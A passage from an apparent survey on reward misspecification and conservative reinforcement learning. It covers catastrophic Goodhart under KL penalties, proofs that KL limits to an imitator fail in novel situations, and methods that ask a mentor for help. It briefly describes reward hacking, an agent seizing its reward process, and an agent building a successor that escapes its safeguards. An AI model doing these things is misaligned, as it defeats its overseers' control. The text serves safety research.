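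Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The name slightly overstates the theorem, in which the policy ends up no better than the reference and, if the true reward is light-tailed, hardly any worse. But if the true reward is also heavy-tailed, a KL limit doesn't control its average. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that sets out the same argument, notes that the true reward could then fall without limit. This case seems more worrying for a robot, since its rarest accidents may do far more harm than its ordinary ones.

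To turn a distribution of rewards into a policy, Kwa and colleagues reweight a language model's whole answers according to their proxy reward. They then give each token its probability under the reweighted distribution, given the text so far. The divergence over whole answers is the expected sum of the per-token divergences, so those also vanish. The construction works because, in text generation, adding a token has a completely predictable result and the reward depends only on the finished text. A robot in a partly random world can't choose its future as precisely, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

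A KL penalty can still fail in this way when it measures occupancy instead of actions. The correlation theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't rule out the failure either, because its penalty is proportional to the proxy's standard deviation, which is infinite for the 1/t² reward.

A harsher measure of distance does help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the *Rényi divergence* of order α,

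D_α(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ p(a) · [p(a)/q(a)]^(α−1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). Larger orders give more weight to large probability ratios. The policy in the first row of the table has a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats but a Rényi divergence of 4.6 nats at order 2 and 10.4 nats at order 3.

Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average proxy reward finite, provided the reward's tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to a change of scale. This condition covers many heavy tails but not power laws. For the 1/t² reward, a limit of order 3 is still enough. By Hölder's inequality, the mean is below 2.52 · exp(2D₃/3), which is 4.9 at a limit of 1 nat. Order 2 isn't quite enough, because the reward's variance is infinite. A quantilizer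 with q = 0.1 also works and has an average proxy reward of 6.3. The limits that work keep the average proxy reward from growing without bound, but they don't show that the remaining proxy gain is a true gain.

### Light tails and independent errors

With light tails, a KL limit caps the average reward, and the cap on the gain shrinks to zero as the limit does. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without limit.

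The reward-tilted formula shows why independence matters. Its factor exp(proxy/β) splits into exp(true reward/β) · exp(error/β). If the error is independent of the true reward under the reference, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so normalisation cancels that average. If the tilted distribution exists, the true reward then has the same distribution as if the designers had trained on it directly at the same β.

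For example, suppose the true reward and the error are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. At β = 1, training on the proxy raises the true reward by 4 and the error by 1, with a KL divergence of 2.5 nats. Training on the true reward alone would raise it by the same 4 with only 2 nats, so the error in the proxy adds 0.5 nats without reducing the true reward.

This argument fails when the error depends on true quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives the extra factor that appears in this case, and gives a two-outcome example in which training lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. The kerb robot has the same problem. Its proxy scores cutting through traffic 10 points too high and the other two actions correctly, so the harm doesn't require a heavy tail.

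It also isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. The true reward follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The error has mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Nearly all the outcomes with the very highest proxy scores come from this middle band, because a large error can raise the score only there. In the limit, their true reward is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because selection still favours the top of the band. Either way, the true reward levels off however hard one selects.

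Two other papers treat optimisation as this kind of selection, which discards every option below a rising proxy threshold. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) assume that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. By their rule of thumb for thick tails, a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal justifies discarding only about half of the options, and safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also construct a case in which the error's tail depends on the goal and selection drives the goal towards minus infinity, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal.

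Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent when both are normally distributed. The goal still rises with the proxy if the goal varies more than the error does. They also give an example that complicates the rule that heavier tails are worse, where large errors tend to accompany small values of the goal. Selection then pushes the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the power-law tail is *lighter*. So how errors relate to the goal can matter as much as their size.

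### What open reward models look like

A reward model is a network trained on people's preferences to score answers. Kwa and colleagues examined two public ones, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text both looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Text from a chat model is a much more realistic reference than random tokens, so the results overall suggest light tails. If the proxy is light-tailed, the error usually is too, although two heavy-tailed components could in principle cancel out.

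Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored about 2.2, and Llama's probability of producing it was around e^(−1,340). A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only two or three hundredths of a point. A policy at the same distance that drew every answer from the best two in a million of Llama's own answers would gain far more. The team therefore did not find, in these reward models, the large score gains at small divergence that the theorem relies on.

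These results are only partly reassuring. A power law running through the whole distribution would probably have shown up, because with the 1/t² reward the largest of 16,000 draws would typically be above 100. But an isolated fault that affects one answer in a million would probably not appear in the sample, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

Zhang and colleagues agree that widely used open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to attack a reward model with strings of tokens, under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the reward model's scores became heavier than a normal distribution's. A Rényi penalty reduced the effect. This shows that light tails on ordinary text don't guarantee light tails under attack. It doesn't test the theorem directly, because the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy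 rather than under a policy already trained to exploit the model.

Future rewards may also take more extreme values than preference scores. The forum post's examples are agents rewarded in money and physics simulators in which exploiting a bug can produce values thousands of times larger than normal. There is little theory for that case. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-penalised learning with an imperfect model, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails as an open problem.

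### Would training find such a policy?

Kwa and colleagues prove only that policies with huge proxy reward and almost no KL divergence exist. With a fixed penalty and a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow, and then the true reward may grow too.

They are more pessimistic about systems that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the exploits are extreme enough, making them slightly less often reduces the proxy reward far more than a large drop in quality does, so the policy sacrifices quality.

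A reader of the forum post raised a good practical objection. Training has to encounter an extreme reward to learn from it, and developers could then spot the outlier. The worked example supports this, since a run that sampled a billion answers from the reference would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing even one reward above one million. The post's reply concedes that detection would be possible, though difficult, and shifts the concern to future systems that might work out a high-reward action without having tried it.

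Training can sometimes reach the extreme gradually. In a small test, Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model on an ordinary reward plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". They adjusted the KL penalty throughout training to aim for a fixed target. The model first wrote sensible text with a few too many instances of "the", then filled its answers with the word as the proxy reward passed one billion. Each extra "the" raised the reward, so training could reach the extreme in small steps. A fault without rewarded steps leading to it would be much harder to find.

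The simplest remedy is to bound the reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the average reward can rise by at most √(KL/2), which is less than 0.01 for a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. The bound has to apply to each reward. Squashing the average instead makes things worse, because a policy whose average is already very large gains almost nothing by raising it further and does best by returning to the reference.

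Bounding the reward can also hide important outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose clipped reward no longer reflects very large profits and losses, which may matter most. Bounding also rules out only unlimited gains from a mistaken reward. At a divergence of 1 nat, the gain is capped at 0.71, which is most of the available range. A finite error can still cause harm, as when the kerb robot learned to drive into traffic for a mistaken reward of 5.

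### A reference that only imitates

Designers rarely have a trusted policy as a program, so they train a network to predict records of what trusted people did. The usual reference policy for a chatbot is such a predictor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* whether a policy that stays close to the predictor also stays close to the people the predictor imitates.

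KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy that is close to an imitator can be far from the driver it imitates, even if the imitation is good. Distances on a map are different, because two places near a third can't be very far from each other. Suppose a trusted driver never cuts through traffic, and an imitator does so with probability 1%. KL(driver‖imitator) is about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A new policy that cuts through 10% of the time has a divergence of about 0.14 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the driver, because it sometimes does what the driver never does.

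The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters. Training an imitator reduces KL(driver‖imitator), which hardly changes if the imitator gives a small probability to actions the driver would never take. A reward-seeking policy can then take those actions more often.

More data should shrink the 1% at ordinary kerbs, but it may not shrink it at all in situations that have never occurred before, which are the subject of Cohen and colleagues' central theorem. Suppose the robot has recorded 10,000 hours of a careful driver, and it has never snowed. One hypothesis is that the driver is always careful. Another is that the driver is careful until the first snowfall and then drives at full speed. Both predict the records equally well, so another 10,000 hours without snow would not help tell them apart. An open-minded imitator may give the second hypothesis a low probability at the start,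 but more driving without snow will not lower it.

To make this exact, Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that averages the predictions of every program that could generate the data. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more, a formal version of Occam's razor. As records come in, the predictor shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them well. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of a thing is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it.

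The theorem says that when an unprecedented event E occurs, some policy achieves a reward above any chosen level v short of the maximum, at a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

Δ = K(reward function) + K(E) + K(v · h) + d bits.

Here h is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, d is a fixed constant that covers a search procedure and a few "if" statements, and one bit is 0.69 nats. The term K(v · h) is a technical addition that makes the search computable. Because v is adjustable, this term can stay at a few dozen bits even for a very long history. The bound has no term for the number of recorded hours or the driver's carefulness.

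The proof builds the snow hypothesis for every program at once:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with a predicted reward above v. Call the policy it finds the optimiser.
2. Give each program in the mixture a twin, which behaves identically until E occurs and then acts as the optimiser. The twin needs at most Δ extra bits.
3. Each twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of its original's weight. The two make the same predictions until E occurs, so the records cannot change that ratio.
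4. When E occurs, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the optimiser's probability, which limits the KL divergence to Δ bits.

The optimiser incurs this penalty essentially once. If the snow hypotheses have a combined probability of one in a thousand, switching to flat-out driving adds at most 6.9 nats of KL divergence. Every reckless action is then evidence for those hypotheses, so the imitator assigns a higher probability to further reckless actions. The policy can also copy the imitator exactly until the first snowfall, which adds no KL divergence, and keep its entire KL budget for afterwards.

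A limit on the KL divergence per step is a poor defence when the divergence needed is a fixed total, because a long run of small steps can add up to it. Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits, the length of a couple of lines of code, which makes the required total 693 nats. A limit of 20 nats on a single chatbot conversation would be well below that, so the theorem wouldn't show that the limit fails. But an agent allowed 0.01 nats per step could accumulate 693 nats in 69,300 steps. The theorem doesn't specify Δ for any real system, and whether a given limit is low enough depends heavily on that value.

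### Why more data helps so slowly

As experience accumulates, fewer simple events remain that have never happened. The simplest new event in a person's second month of life is much simpler than the simplest new event in their most recent month. Designers who want a KL limit to rule out near-maximal reward can therefore relax it a little as the records grow.

However, they can relax it only very slightly. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The trigger can be as simple as reaching a particular time step, and some very large step numbers have very short descriptions.

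That result allows the event to be extremely far in the future, but a similar conclusion holds over shorter waits. Between any time step t and step 2t lies a power of two, and specifying which one takes about log₂ log₂ t bits, plus a constant and some minor overhead. The log₂ log₂ t term grows slowly, from about 4.3 bits after a million steps to 5.3 after a trillion.

### Total variation does worse

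Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, a familiar alternative to KL divergence, is a worse measure to constrain, even when the imitator is perfect. Under a total-variation limit, the only actions that become more likely than under the reference are those with the highest expected proxy reward.

Total variation penalizes every unit of moved probability equally, wherever it goes. In the kerb example, a limit of 0.05 lets the robot move five percentage points. It moves all five from waiting to cutting through traffic, which rises from 1% to 6%, while crossing at the signal stays at 9%. If the reference never cut through traffic, the robot would still move five points there, whereas a KL penalty would keep the probability at zero. The weakness therefore comes from using KL with a reference that gives every action some probability, and a measure that ignores probability ratios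 loses the one protection KL has.

### How far the argument reaches

The ideal predictor is uncomputable, so nobody will use it as a reference. Cohen and colleagues answer that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that come closer to it. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the proof doesn't require an imitator that considers every possible program, only one that gives some weight to "careful until E, then something else". An imitator that excluded all such hypotheses would escape the theorem, but it would have to be confident about situations it had never seen, and that confidence could be wrong in other ways.

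A more serious gap is that the theorem proves a policy exists without showing that training would find it. The theorem's optimiser comes from an exhaustive search that uses a model of the world. A policy that learns by trial and error gets no reward signal from a snowfall that never occurs in training, so it has no obvious way to learn how to act in one. The argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that can plan, recognise a new situation and then work out which actions would score highly. It also assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could get the highest possible reward by seizing control of the reward process itself. The theorem would still hold if the highest-scoring behaviour in the snow were harmless.

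Real networks may also generalise differently. Standard language models give every token some probability, so they too never rule any behaviour out completely. But they may not favour behaviours with short programs, and the probability they leave for the dangerous behaviour could be much smaller or much larger than 2^(−Δ). In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, a language model playing a teacher learned to say nothing, which supports the narrower claim that simple behaviour unlike a human's can incur only a small KL penalty.

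The two failures also call for different repairs. Bounding the reward deals with unlimited proxy gains, but it doesn't help with the failure in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, where rewards already lie between 0 and 1. A cap on probability ratios helps with both. If the imitator gives reckless driving in snow a one-in-a-thousand chance, a quantilizer that chooses a whole course of behaviour with q = 0.1 raises that chance to at most 1%, whereas a KL limit of 6.9 nats would let it become certain. The cap still relies on the imitator's probabilities, and one in a thousand may be far too high. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose replacing the imitator with a more pessimistic one that asks for help when it is unsure.

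## Proofs about staying in familiar states or handing over control

A robot with no one to ask for help can still try to avoid situations that are missing from its training data. The obvious method is to fit a density model, which estimates how common each state-action pair is in the data, and forbid any pair below a threshold. This doesn't always keep the robot in familiar situations, because an action that is common in the data can still lead to a state where every available action is rare.

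### Looking ahead for unfamiliar states

Suppose the delivery robot may only use state-action pairs that make up at least 2% of its recorded trips. At a fork, it can enter a covered walkway or follow the pavement to a depot and park there. Human drivers took the walkway more often, but switched off the recorder at the gate at its far end. The walkway is too narrow to turn round in, and the records contain almost no reversing or waiting.

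| Route | Share of data at the fork | One step later | From then on, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 20% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Pavement | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The 2% rule allows both routes at the fork. A robot that picks the walkway can follow the rule until it reaches the gate, where every option violates it.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, score each action by the least familiar moment it will lead to, assuming the robot acts as well as possible afterwards. Let E(s, a) = −ln P(s, a) be the unfamiliarity of a pair, where P is its density in the data. The score is

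G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions a₁, a₂, … of [ max over t ≥ 0 of E(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The walkway scores 6.9 because the robot cannot avoid the gate, and the pavement scores 3.0. The 2% threshold corresponds to a limit on G of −ln 0.02, or 3.9, which allows only the pavement.

Nobody has to search through infinite futures to compute G. It is enough to start with G = E and repeat the update

G(s, a) ← max{ E(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) },

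where s′ is the state that action a leads to. This is the usual method for computing long-run reward, with a maximum in place of the sum. The first sweep raises the middle of the walkway from 1.9 to 6.9, because the gate comes next. The second sweep raises the entrance to 6.9 as well.

A robot whose current pair has G at or below −ln c is guaranteed a way to keep every later pair at a density of at least c. Every pair has some continuation whose G is no higher, so the robot can always keep G within the limit. Because G is never below E, this also keeps the density at or above c. G works much like a Lyapunov function in control theory, an energy-like quantity that some control can always keep from rising. The formula for G also picks out the largest region where this guarantee holds, so it forbids no more than the guarantee requires.

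Planning further ahead with the simple density rule doesn't solve the problem. For any planning length, Kang and colleagues construct data on which the rule fails, even if the planner knows the dynamics and the densities perfectly. Their agent moves along a line of numbered positions, starting at 0, and earns +1 for each step right and −1 for each step left. For a planner that looks ten steps ahead, the data contain ten steps to the right, ten to the left, and standing still at the left end, each with a share of 1/22. The last 1/22 is spread over so many actions at the right end that each is extremely rare. The planner finds ten familiar, rewarding steps and goes right. One step later, no ten-step plan satisfies the rule, and the data contain no step back. The limit on G instead sends the agent left, where it loses 10 points on the way but can then stay in familiar territory for good.

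These guarantees assume that an action in a given state always has the same result. On wet leaves, the same braking command can leave the robot in different places, and the formula does not account for this randomness. The robot also has to learn G from data, and the proof for a learned G discounts future unfamiliarity by a factor γ per step, so the guarantee weakens over time. With γ = 0.99 and no other errors, a 2% threshold guarantees only about 0.002% after 100 steps, and practically nothing after 500. Kang and colleagues show that the discount is unnecessary for systems that settle after a known number of steps.

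The method's usefulness depends heavily on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues compute G for a system that spirals away from its resting point unless something corrects it. When the data come from random, mostly small actions, the system can remain in familiar states indefinitely only if it starts in a tiny area around the resting point. It can do so from most of the familiar area when the data come from a noisy controller that steers back towards that point. Like any method that stays close to recorded data, this one can repeat mistakes in the data.

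### Asking when plausible models disagree

A robot with a helper has another option, which is to hand over when it can't tell what a trusted person would do. The pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues recommend comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It holds a collection of models of the demonstrator, here the careful driver. Each model's weight rises when it predicts the driver's choices well. The imitator's own choices do not count as evidence, so it can't mistake its habits for the driver's. At each step it does the following:

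1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the driver to act.

At an ordinary kerb, three plausible models might look like this:

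| Model of the driver | Wait | Cross at the signal | Cut through traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0 |

The imitator asks for help 8% of the time and never cuts through traffic. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weighted the three models equally would cut through 0.33% of the time, and a reward-seeking policy could amplify that. If model C is the driver who turns reckless at the first snowfall, then when it snows, C gives cutting through a probability of 1, while A and B give it 0. Every action then has probability 0 under at least one model, so every minimum is 0 and the imitator is certain to ask.

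If the driver's true policy is among the kept models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the driver does. Replacing the imitator's probabilities with the driver's, which are at least as large, can only lower a policy's KL divergence, so

KL(new policy‖driver) ≤ KL(new policy‖imitator).

Any policy within 5 nats of the imitator is therefore within 5 nats of the driver, however strange the situation. If the driver would never do something, any finite KL limit forbids it. Likewise, if a policy makes no action more than ten times as likely as the imitator does, it makes no action more than ten times as likely as the driver does. The true policy always stays among the kept models with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. Setting α to a thousandth of w makes this probability at least 99.9%.

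A policy trained under such a limit may have no acceptable action left, so Cohen and colleagues let it decline to act, ideally with a human stepping in. This would be useless if it happened all the time. For the imitator itself, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that

expected sum over all steps of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A · (24/w + 12)/α³,

where A is the number of actions. Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking has to shrink towards zero, but the requests need never stop. For example, an imitator that asks with probability 1/√t at step t has a finite sum of cubes. It makes about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and keeps making them, ever more rarely.

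The bound is extremely loose. In a toy example, the imitator stands in for a travel agent who picks restaurant features for three fussy clients. It has 3¹² (531,441) models to choose from, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. About 12,300 steps per run called for a recommendation, so it asked on roughly 4% of them. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on requests is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than any real system could run and still be within the limit.

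Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound how much more likely a bad event becomes when the imitator replaces the demonstrator. An event that the demonstrator would never cause stays impossible as long as the true policy remains among the kept models. The guarantee is much weaker for events that are possible but unlikely. Because the demonstrator supplies the action whenever the imitator asks, an action's total probability can exceed the demonstrator's by a factor of up to one plus the probability of asking, and these factors multiply over a long run. With the toy example's numbers, the theorem's upper bound on an event's probability is below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator has more than 10¹⁶ zeros after the decimal point.

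In exchange, the proof is very general. Earlier guarantees for imitation, including those of Ross and Bagnell, assume that the task restarts, so a failure in one attempt doesn't carry over to the next. This proof covers a task that never restarts, and the environment may respond in any way, provided its response to an action doesn't depend on who chose it. The main requirement is that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the models, which is hard to satisfy when the demonstrator is human. Designers also need some idea of the true policy's initial weight to set α.

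The imitator is not practical yet. A version that considers every program is uncomputable, like the ideal predictor. Restricting it to programs that run in time proportional to the length of their input makes it computable in principle, but still far too slow. A group of neural networks could stand in for the kept models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every serious possibility. For example, networks trained on the same dry roads could easily all give the same wrong answer in the snow.

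### Asking when no known state is close

A less demanding test of unfamiliarity is whether the robot has been anywhere similar before. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses this idea where some mistakes are irreparable. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows what the mentor's policy would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent never sees these probabilities, because in practice one can observe only whether a catastrophe happened.

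Without further restrictions the problem is hopeless. They proved that any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The mentor's rule may be so intricate that answers in old states say too little about new ones. A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, together with an assumption called *local generalization*:

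|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there. Under the inequality, following advice from a similar state adds at most L times the distance between the two states to the risk of catastrophe. For example, if the mentor once drove straight over a 2 cm kerb and L is 0.02 per centimetre, doing the same at a 3 cm kerb adds at most two percentage points of risk. If the danger jumps at 2.5 cm because the robot's underside hits the edge, the assumption fails when the state records only the kerb's height. A better description of the state would place those two kerbs far apart.

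Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent is never reset, and some states may be impossible to leave. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying actions cannot safely find out which is which.

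At each step, the agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action. It then looks for an earlier state, within distance ε of the current one, where it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it asks for help, copies the mentor's action and stores the answer. It also occasionally asks at random, to give the learning algorithm examples.

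A wrong prediction that passes the distance test adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe, because the mentor took the same action nearby. The learning algorithm also makes a limited number of wrong predictions. Plaut and colleagues shrink ε as the planned run of T steps gets longer, so that Lε times the number of wrong predictions goes to zero. The agent's *total* extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, therefore goes to zero as well. This is a much stronger result than a vanishing average risk per step, which could still add up to a certain catastrophe.

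Safety alone doesn't guarantee reward, since a robot that never moves is very safe but earns nothing. But the agent never uses the payoffs, so the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that encode the chance of moving into any given set of states. The guarantee then implies that the agent visits roughly the same states as the mentor would have. The agent also mostly acts like the mentor in those states, so it earns nearly the same reward.

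Apart from constants and logarithms, the total shortfall in reward and the number of requests over T steps both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions in the description of a state. Their averages per step go to zero, but very slowly when n is large. If constants are ignored, the agent asks on about 3% of a million steps when n = 1 and on 53% when n = 10. Getting the rate down to 1% takes 10⁸ steps when n = 1 and 10⁴⁴ when n = 10. The decline is slow because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of states, and the number of small regions in that space grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from a set of recorded demonstrations could help a great deal.

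The proof also assumes that the agent can measure exactly how far its state is from the nearest relevant example, though it doesn't need to know L or construct the right description of a state. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of OOD inputs, which they call a major open problem. The agent must also observe the full state, and the method requires a lot of computation.

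### Making novelty look costly

The hypothesis that a careful driver turns reckless at the first snowfall made an ordinary imitator unsafe, but a similar hypothesis about the world can serve as a safeguard. Suppose an agent gives serious weight to the possibility that everything will stay normal until something new happens, such as the first snowfall, and then turn dreadful. If the agent has been doing well so far, it has a strong reason to avoid causing anything new.

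Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a pessimistic agent that can consult a mentor. It gathers the most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, say 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome across those models. For any event in a suitable class, Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause that event for the first time. The designers don't have to specify which events they want to avoid. But the agent's rule for consulting its mentor is complicated, and the proof doesn't establish how quickly the agent catches up with the mentor.

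Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect more simply in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it could receive −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. The name refers to pay so generous that an employee won't risk leaving.

The agent predicts its future with the same kind of mixture over all programs as in the theorem about imitators. For any event E with a short description, the mixture includes worlds that behave normally until E and then pay −L forever. Past experience without E can't rule these worlds out. If they have a combined probability of p when E occurs, the agent's expected average reward from then on is at most

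1 − (L + 1) · p.

A mentor takes control whenever the best expected value falls to −1 or below, and keeps it until the value recovers. The value must fall this far once the suspicion p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% when L = 999.

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, but they do so less and less often. The agent's prospects are then close to those of its best mentor, or better, at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. This also takes a long time. With the schedule in the proof and γ = 0.99, the chance of starting a random handover at step one million is 1%, but each handover lasts about 230 steps, so mentors are still in charge about 70% of the time. At step one billion, they are in charge about 26% of the time.

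The safety theorem applies to any event E that a program can recognise. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the event's Kolmogorov complexity and C is a constant, the reward-seeking part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has. A larger L requires more precedents. If L is a thousand times the minimum, the reward-seeking part cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences of E.

Every extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L the theorem requires. The expected number of steps the agent gives up for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w), where w is now the initial weight of the true world-model. This limit is proportional to L, so covering events that take 50 more bits to describe multiplies it by about 10¹⁵. The actual number of handovers may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

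Some handovers would also look pointless. The robot might call its mentor at step 1,048,576 when nothing unusual is happening, because that number is a power of two and so has a short description.

Ebtekar and Cohen list several limits of their approach. Nobody can compute the agent exactly, though they hope neural networks can approximate this kind of prediction well enough. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it can't achieve even simple things that are beyond all its mentors. The mentors must be safe even when they take over a situation that another policy created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

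### What each guarantee needs

| Method | Helper | Dynamics | Recognising the unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov density model | None | Deterministic, known or well learned | Accurate densities |
| Pessimistic imitator | A demonstrator whose true policy is among the models | Any that treat the two alike | Disagreement between plausible models |
| Asking when far from known states | A mentor from a known, learnable class | Similar states respond similarly to the mentor's actions | Exact distances |
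| Golden Handcuffs | One or more safe mentors | Any that the mixture of programs includes | Short programs that single out the moment |

None of these methods lets an agent explore the unknown by itself. A robot with a Lyapunov density model has to turn back at its first kerb, and someone else must collect data on the street before it can go further. Ideally that person would also demonstrate how to get out of trouble, since this enlarges the area the robot can use. The pessimistic imitator and Plaut and colleagues' agent can learn about the street from a helper, but they are guaranteed only to match that helper. Golden Handcuffs allows the agent to do better than its mentors by pursuing reward in circumstances it already knows. It is the most ambitious of the four methods and one of the furthest from working code.

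The three methods that use a helper require less of the helper than ordinary supervision requires of a supervisor. A supervisor who watches and intervenes must recognise a dangerous sequence of actions in time. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might fail to do this even if they would never stumble into the same danger themselves. In the three methods, the agent decides when to ask for help, so the helper only has to know something safe to do next.

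This is a smaller demand, but it can still be too much if the request for help comes late. A driver who takes over when one wheel is already hanging off the kerb may have no safe action left. Plaut and colleagues address this by proving that the agent's states stay close to those the mentor would have reached. The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs covers only which actions the agent will not be the first to take, so its mentors could take over in a bad position that the agent reached through familiar moves. The lookahead in a Lyapunov density model could in principle trigger the request at the fork, before the robot enters the walkway, but none of the proofs covers combining lookahead with requests for help.

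## Simulated control from fixed data: avoiding unfamiliar actions and states

The proofs about familiar states assumed exact densities or a helper the learner could consult. Most experimenters have only a fixed set of recordings and a simulator for testing the policies they learn from it. Even before the robot moves, the network that scores actions tends to give its highest scores to actions missing from the recordings, and much of the experimenters' work addresses this problem.

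### Why unrecorded actions look too good

Most offline methods learn a *value function* Q(s, a), an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For each recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)).

Everything here comes from the records except π(s′), the action that the current policy would take next. Training also pushes the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated values. If the action it chooses isn't in the records, that action's estimated value is only the network's extrapolation.

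Suppose ten actions missing from the data are all worth 0, and the network's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, and the policy picks that action. A robot that could practise would try the action, get no reward and lower its estimate, but an offline learner never tries it, so the error remains.

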